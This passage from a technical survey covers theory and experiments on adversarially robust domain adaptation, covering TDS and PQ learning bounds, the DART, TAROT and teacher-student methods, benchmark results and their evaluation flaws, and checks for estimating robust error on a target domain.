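Stavropoulos then redefines agnostic TDS learning so that a learner may accept only if its shift multiaccuracy error is at most ε. This version is at least as hard as agnostic learning, because the learner must accept when there is no shift, and by another result from November 2026, any algorithm that produces such classifiers yields an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. In the statistical query (SQ) model, agnostic learning of halfspaces on n-dimensional Gaussian data with excess error ε takes time n^Ω(1/ε²). Replacing ε with √ε gives a lower bound of n^Ω(1/ε) for the new version. The best known upper bound is n^Õ(1/ε²). For ε = 0.1, the exponents in the lower and upper bounds are 10 and 100, ignoring constants.

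The lower bound applies only to the new definition. Under the old definition, the best known lower bound is n^Ω̃(log(1/ε)). The statistical query (SQ) lower bound for agnostic learning doesn't apply there, because polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error such as 1.1·opt + ε for halfspaces on Gaussian data.

Stavropoulos also determines the number of examples needed, up to a quadratic gap. Let m be the sample size at which the Rademacher complexity of the class under the source falls to about ε. Then m examples are enough, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε, and on the order of √m are necessary, even with noise-free labels. The lower bound, from *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026), again uses the birthday problem. Draw m source inputs, split them in half, and let the target be uniform over one half. Some classifier in the class outputs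 1 noticeably more often on the target than on the source. But a sample of far fewer than √m target inputs is unlikely to contain repeats, so it looks like an ordinary source sample.

### Perturbations chosen after training

Goldwasser and colleagues cover small perturbations as a special case, but only if the adversary alters the inputs before the learner chooses what to reject. They judge each answer by the true label of the altered input, as Gourdeau and colleagues did when they proved robust learning impossible. Abstention helps in the construction used for that proof. If the adversary fills the test set with copies of the altered input on which the two candidate rules disagree, Rejectron rejects that input because both rules fit the source data.

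A deployed classifier usually faces an adversary who moves last, altering inputs after training. A PQ guarantee can then fail, as it does for the class that defeats proper robust learners. The classifiers in that class differ only at their weak points, which never occur in unaltered data, so on such data Rejectron rejects nothing and makes no errors. But if the true rule has no weak points near the 2,000 inputs that occur, and all 1,000 weak points of h, the classifier Rejectron returns, lie near them, the adversary can fool h on half of the inputs. If the altered inputs had been in the test set, Rejectron would have rejected them, because the true rule fits the source data and disagrees with h on every altered input.

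None of the PQ and TDS theorems in this section bounds robust error against an adversary who picks from a general perturbation set after training. A weaker guarantee is possible when the adversary has only k known ways to alter an input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a PQ learner can handle k target distributions with total error at most ε if it runs on a mixture of them and the source at accuracy ε/(k + 1). If each distribution consists of target inputs altered in one of the k ways, this total also bounds how often any of the alterations makes the learner predict wrongly instead of abstaining, even if the adversary chooses after training. The adversary can still force abstentions. The number of labels grows like 1/ε², so allowing the adversary to flip any one bit of a 100-bit string multiplies the number of labels by about 10,000. The usual perturbation sets for images are far too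 large for this method.

With high probability, the label-query learner for halfspaces is correct on every input it accepts, so a later perturbation can't cause a wrong answer if correctness is judged by the perturbed input's own label. The perturbation may make the learner abstain, though, and Klivans and colleagues don't bound how often. For example, if the source inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the learner may reject every input that an adversary pushes slightly out of that subspace.

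For intersections of halfspaces, the learner can extend a clean-error certificate to robust error by counting the unlabelled target inputs near the hyperplanes that define h. As before, robust error is at most clean error plus the share of inputs close enough to the boundary for the adversary to move them across it, and the count gives an upper bound on that share. If the TDS learner certifies a clean target error of at most 2%, and at most 3% of target inputs lie that close to a hyperplane, the robust error is at most 5%.

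## Training methods for robust domain adaptation and their measured results

Researchers train a single neural network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They usually start from an upper bound on robust target error and turn its terms into a training objective. Every such bound contains a term that depends on target labels, so they either assume that this term is small or replace it with a loss on pseudo-labels.

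Two of the three methods below are abbreviated DART. Wang and colleagues introduced Divergence Aware adveRsarial Training in *DART* in 2024, and Huang and colleagues used the same abbreviation for Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training in November 2025. From here on, DART means the 2024 method.

### DART: aligning the source with an attacked target

Since an attack amounts to a further shift of the target, Wang and colleagues apply the classical bound to perturbed versions of the target. Apart from sampling error, they obtain

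robust target error of h ≤ clean source error of h + 2 · max (discrepancy + joint error),

where the maximum is over all perturbed targets. The factor 2 comes from the way the proof combines two separate maxima. Applying the classical bound only to the perturbed target that is worst for h gives the same result without it.

In the first worked example, suppose the inputs outside the two bands are evenly spread. With a reach of 0.05, the adversary can add 13% of the target to the 20% already in the gap where the source has no inputs. The largest discrepancy is then 33%, and the joint error is 0 because no attack causes errors at the threshold 0.5. Without the factor 2, the bound for a threshold with no clean source errors is 33%. The true worst case is about 17%, at the threshold 0.3.

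To avoid training a separate classifier to estimate the joint error, Wang and colleagues replace the best joint classifier with the one in training. But the right side of the bound then contains twice the robust target error of that classifier, so the inequality is trivially true and guarantees nothing. It still suggests an objective, which is to minimize

source loss + max [ a · domain difference + b · pseudo-label loss ],

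where the maximum is over perturbations of the target inputs, and a and b are weights. The domain difference compares the network's features for source and perturbed target inputs. Most of the experiments use DANN's measure, which is how well a second network can tell the domains apart. The perturbations come from *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that increases the bracketed sum and then projects it back into the allowed set. They therefore attack the alignment of the domains as well as the labels.

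An ordinary DANN model supplies the first pseudo-labels. DART then periodically checks the network's clean target accuracy and, whenever that accuracy has improved, uses the network to relabel the target data. In the experiments, this check used labelled target images, and a learner without target labels could not measure the error of the pseudo-labels.

#### Results on 46 pairs of domains

Wang and colleagues also released DomainRobust, a testbed with four benchmarks: the five datasets of digits, PACS, Office-Home (65 kinds of objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs) and VisDA (12 kinds of objects in computer-rendered and real images). The table gives clean and robust target accuracy, averaged over all pairs of domains in each benchmark. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 2/255, and the test used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

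| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the source | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| TRADES on fixed pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
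| DART, clean source images | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
| DART, perturbed source images | 77.8 / 73.9 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's predictions under attack. ARTUDA combines TRADES with DANN. SRoUDA trains adversarially on pseudo-labels while continuing to adjust the network that produces them.

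Most of the improvement over source-only training comes from using pseudo-labels. On PACS, TRADES on fixed pseudo-labels raises robust accuracy from 47.0% to 71.1%, and DART adds another 1.5 points. On Office-Home, DART with clean source images does slightly worse than the TRADES baseline. That baseline is a practical version of the two-stage method that has a guarantee, except that it trains one network instead of taking a vote.

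Experiments on three pairs show what each part of DART contributes. All figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Variant | SVHN → MNIST | SynthDigits → MNIST-M | Photos → sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DART | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| No domain difference | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| No pseudo-label loss | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Fixed pseudo-labels | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| Pseudo-labels always from the current network | 95.9% | 63.4% | 67.9% |
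| TRADES with DART's updated pseudo-labels | 96.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

On SVHN → MNIST, better pseudo-labels account for most of DART's advantage over TRADES. DART reaches 85.1% and TRADES 84.7% with fixed pseudo-labels, while DART reaches 98.2% and TRADES 96.6% with updated ones. The remaining advantage is 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 points on each of the other two pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven pairs at 8/255, this time only with PGD. DART was better than the other methods on average, but not on every pair. On the photographs-to-paintings pair, its robust accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 29.7% for TRADES on fixed pseudo-labels.

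### TAROT: keeping the adversary out of the joint error

In Wang and colleagues' bound, the term that depends on target labels includes the adversary. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, avoid this by comparing one classifier's answer on a perturbed input with another's answer on the original. Say that h *conflicts* with h′ on x if h(z) ≠ h′(x) for some z in U(x). In terms of simple errors, their bound is

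robust target error of h ≤ clean source error of h + D(h) + λ,

where λ is the ordinary joint error, without an adversary. D(h) is the largest value, over classifiers h′ in the class, of how often h conflicts with h′ on the target minus how often the two disagree on clean source inputs.

1. Let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. If h errs at a perturbation z of a target input x, then either h\* mislabels x or h(z) ≠ h\*(x). The robust target error of h is therefore at most the clean target error of h\* plus how often h conflicts with h\* on the target.
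2. By the definition of D(h), this conflict rate is at most D(h) plus how often h and h\* disagree on the source.
3. They disagree on the source at most as often as one of them errs there. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The worked example with a reach of 0.12 shows the advantage of this bound over Deng and colleagues' bound. Every classifier in the example has a robust target error of at least 4%, which raised the joint term in their bound to 4%. In this bound, λ stays at 0 because the threshold 0.5 is correct on clean inputs. The errors that the adversary forces are instead part of D(h), which a learner can estimate without target labels. For the threshold 0.5, D(h) is 12%, so the bound is 12%, compared with an actual robust error of 4%. The learner still has to assume that λ is small.

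The full theorem counts a correct answer as a partial error if its score exceeds the runner-up's by less than a margin ρ. It also adds a term 2εL/ρ, where ε is the adversary's reach and L is the fastest rate at which the network's scores can change near a target input. For one adversarially trained network, Yang and colleagues measured an average rate of about 1,015 at a reach of 8/255. Using that rate for L and setting ρ = 1, the extra term is about 64, while an error rate can't exceed 1. More data doesn't shrink the term. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on such a network's error unless ρ is very large, and then nearly every answer may count as a partial error.

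#### The objective and its results

TAROT minimizes

α · (source loss + estimate of D) + loss on attacked target inputs with pseudo-labels.

To estimate D, TAROT trains a second classifier on the same features to agree with the main one on source inputs and disagree with it on attacked target inputs. It trains the feature extractor to prevent this. In the bound, the main classifier gets the attacked input and the second classifier gets the clean one, but the training loss swaps them. To save time, TAROT computes adversarial examples only against the pseudo-labels and reuses them to estimate D. The pseudo-labels come from a fixed network trained with MDD, an existing adaptation method.

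With α = 0, this becomes adversarial training on pseudo-labels, the natural baseline. The table compares clean and robust target accuracy under AutoAttack. DomainNet has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of objects in several styles.

| Benchmark | Perturbation | SRoUDA | Pseudo-labels only | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 16/255 | 75.5 / 44.2 | 88.0 / 83.0 | 89.3 / 83.3 |
| Office-Home | 16/255 | 65.5 / 42.5 | 66.0 / 44.4 | 68.3 / 46.8 |
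| VisDA, rendered → real | 8/255 | 24.4 / 0.2 | 66.7 / 37.8 | 67.1 / 37.8 |
| DomainNet, 20 pairs | 4/255 | 29.6 / 19.1 | 28.5 / 19.6 | 35.7 / 22.2 |

The averages in this table come from the results for individual pairs, because the paper's average for SRoUDA on Office-Home is wrong. The paper lists 58.0 / 33.4, which is the result for a single pair, clip art to art. The correct average reduces TAROT's lead over SRoUDA in robust accuracy from 13.4 points to 4.3.

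TAROT improves robust target accuracy over the pseudo-label baseline by 2 to 3 points on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the other two. Its gains are larger on domains other than the target. When adapting from art to photographs with a perturbation size of 8/255, TAROT reached 64.2% robust accuracy on art, compared with 19.4% for the baseline, and 35.2% on clip art, which neither method had seen, compared with 31.4%. The gain on art is expected because TAROT trains on the labelled art images throughout, while the baseline uses them only to train its teacher.

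At large perturbations, the network's initial weights affect robust accuracy far more than the training objective does. All networks in the table started from one that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Without this pretraining, robust accuracy at 16/255 with photographs as the target domain fell from 39.5% to 0.05% for the baseline and from 41.7% to 0.8% for TAROT. At 2/255, robust accuracy fell by less than 3 points for each method.

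### Making a finished adaptation model robust

Huang and colleagues first train an ordinary adaptation model, then freeze it and use it as the teacher of a robust student. They argue that robust training and adaptation interfere with each other when one network does both. Without target labels, a network trained to give the same answer on clean and attacked inputs can do so by changing its correct answer on the clean input to match its wrong answer on the attacked one. A frozen teacher prevents this because its answers on clean inputs stay the same.

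Let g be the teacher and η its clean target error. Applying the triangle inequality once to clean inputs and once to attacked ones gives

clean target error of h + robust target error of h ≤ how often h disagrees with g + how often h conflicts with g + 2η,

where both rates are on the target. Huang and colleagues state this for an ideal target classifier, but it holds for any g. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, even under attack, both of its errors equal η and the bound is exact. The method assumes that η is small and cannot measure it without target labels.

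The student's training loss has three parts, all computed on target inputs:

- the difference between the teacher's prediction on a clean input and the student's on the attacked version
- the difference between their predictions on the clean input
- the squared difference between their features on the clean input

The two prediction losses give more weight to inputs on which the teacher is confident. The teacher's pseudo-labels also determine which way the attack pushes each input during training.

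The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack when the first stage uses CDAN.

| Robust training | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 / 12.5 | 68.9 / 18.5 |
| Adversarial training with adaptation | 69.9 / 25.8 | 57.3 / 27.6 |
| TRADES with adaptation | 78.8 / 32.8 | 62.9 / 31.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 88.0 / 84.9 | 66.6 / 63.4 |

The method clearly preserves clean accuracy, but the reported robust accuracies are probably too high. When adapting from art to photographs, accuracy is 71.8% on clean inputs and 72.1% under AutoAttack. Accuracy cannot be higher under attack if the adversary can leave an input unchanged. The undefended network, CDAN, also does suspiciously well. It keeps 18.5% accuracy on Office-Home at an attack limit of 0.1, or about 25/255, while Wang and colleagues' undefended DANN kept only 0.4% at 2/255. Even if the limit of 0.1 applies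 to standardized pixel values, it corresponds to about 6/255, which is still larger than 2/255.

One possible explanation is that the attacks don't target the student. The paper defines an adversarial example as one that maximizes the loss of "the UDA classifier". If that classifier is the frozen teacher, the results show only that the student withstands attacks designed for another network. Huang and colleagues also train and test on the same target images, so the results don't measure how well the student's robustness generalizes to new images.

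Their comparisons with earlier methods don't use the same protocol either. The figures for ARTUDA, RFA and SRoUDA on Office-31 and Office-Home match those that Yang and colleagues obtained at 8/255, including another wrong average for SRoUDA. Comparing results across papers can be misleading even for a single method. On Office-Home, SRoUDA has 38.7% robust accuracy at 2/255 in Wang and colleagues' experiments but 61.3% at 8/255 in Yang and colleagues', averaged over the individual pairs. A larger perturbation can't raise a network's robust accuracy. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues started from a robust network and Wang and colleagues from an ordinary one.

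### How wrong pseudo-labels limit robust accuracy

If a student model predicts the same labels as its teacher even under attack, its robust accuracy equals the teacher's clean accuracy. To do better, its predictions must differ from the teacher's on inputs the teacher misclassifies. This happened on SVHN → MNIST, where DANN had a clean accuracy of 82.6% and adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels from a DANN model reached a robust accuracy of 85.8%. DART reached 98.2%, which shows how much the remaining wrong labels reduced robust accuracy.

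In every DART and TAROT result in the tables of benchmark averages, clean errors make up more than half of the robust error. On DomainNet, TAROT misclassifies 64.3% of clean target inputs, and the adversary adds 13.5 points of error. On the digits, DART with clean source images misclassifies 21.7% of clean target inputs, and the adversary adds 3.9 points. Failed clean adaptation is therefore the most important of the four possible causes of high robust target error here. Robust training can also cause clean errors, but on Office-Home, for example, DART's clean accuracy is at most 2 points below undefended DANN's.

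A network that corrects its own pseudo-labels may also reinforce its mistakes. Compared with fixed pseudo-labels, labels from the current network raised DART's robust accuracy by 10.8 points when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, but lowered it by 7.5 points when adapting from photographs to sketches. Without target labels, a practitioner would not know which case applied.

### Choosing a model without target labels

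To choose settings such as loss weights, learning rates and when to stop training, Wang and colleagues tried 20 random combinations for each method on most benchmarks and kept the network with the best accuracy on labelled target images. They set aside 20% of the target data for this, or 10% on VisDA. They note that their results are therefore an upper bound on what the methods would achieve without such labels. The comparison is still fair in that every method used these labels for tuning, but it has no baseline that trains on them directly.

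Yang and colleagues chose settings by accuracy under a 20-step attack but do not specify which labelled data they used. The settings affect TAROT's accuracy. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased robust target accuracy from 28.7% to 31.7% when adapting from clip art to photographs on DomainNet, but decreased it from 38.7% to 35.5% on VisDA.

Robust accuracy on the source domain can be a poor guide to robust accuracy on the target domain. The table shows average robust accuracy on VisDA under PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 2/255, from experiments by Wang and colleagues.

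| Method | On the source | On the target |
|---|---|---|
| DANN with attacked source and clean target inputs | 68.0% | 36.7% |
| DART, perturbed source images | 64.3% | 70.9% |
| TRADES on the source | 57.7% | 29.5% |
| DART, clean source images | 38.6% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labels | 28.7% | 70.2% |

Selecting by source robustness would pick the first method, whose target accuracy is only about half that of the best. Agreement with pseudo-labels is also an unreliable criterion, because it favours networks that copy the teacher's mistakes. Importance weighting of the source errors would help only if the density ratio were known and bounded.

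No selection rule can solve this problem in general, because the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs can fit two opposite target labellings, as in the impossibility examples of Ben-David and colleagues.

### What benchmark gains say about the theorems

Good benchmark results don't contradict the worst-case theorems, because a benchmark tests a learner on only a few problems. The results show that those problems were not among the hard ones for a learner with the information it had, which often included ImageNet labels, robust pretraining and target labels for tuning. The lower bounds for unsupervised adaptation assume a learner without such information.

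Low robust accuracy doesn't prove that a shift is inherently hard, because a better training method may raise it. Adversarial training on SVHN alone reached 74.7% robust accuracy on MNIST, while DART reached 98.2%. The experiments also don't show whether the voting methods behind the 2026 sample bounds would help in practice, because DART, TAROT and the method of Huang and colleagues all output a single network.

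### Checks before relying on robustness measured on the source

A practitioner can first train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Those it confidently identifies as target inputs may lie where the source provides few labels or none. However, robustness can transfer well even between domains that a network easily tells apart, as it did from the synthetic images of Sehwag and colleagues, and domains that look alike may still have different labels. If many inputs are unfamiliar, a learner that can abstain may be safer.

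The next step is to attack the network on unlabelled target inputs and count how often its answer changes. When the adversary can change the answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the input counts as a robust error whatever its label. If U(x) contains x, this gives an exact formula:

robust error = share of inputs whose answer can change + share whose answer is stable but wrong.

Only the second share requires labels. In the first worked example, attacking unlabelled target inputs exposes a weakness in the 0.42 threshold that clean tests miss. The attack changes the classifier's answer for inputs between 0.37 and 0.40.

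A small labelled target sample can then be used to estimate the share of inputs on which the model's answer is stable under attack but wrong. Suppose an attack changes the answer on 20% of a large unlabelled sample, and 30 of 300 randomly chosen labelled inputs (10%) have stable but wrong answers. The estimated robust error is the sum, 30%, and the labelled sample gives it a 95% margin of about 3.4 points. The true error may be higher, because an attack can miss perturbations that would succeed.

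The attack also needs testing. Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy, and an undefended network should fail almost completely at perturbation sizes known to defeat such networks. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the allowed perturbation grows, and adding more attack steps should eventually make no difference. Wang and colleagues ran these last two checks for the shift from photographs to sketches and found that 20 steps were enough at a perturbation size of 2/255. The labelled target inputs for this test must be separate from any used to choose the model, or the estimate will be too optimistic.
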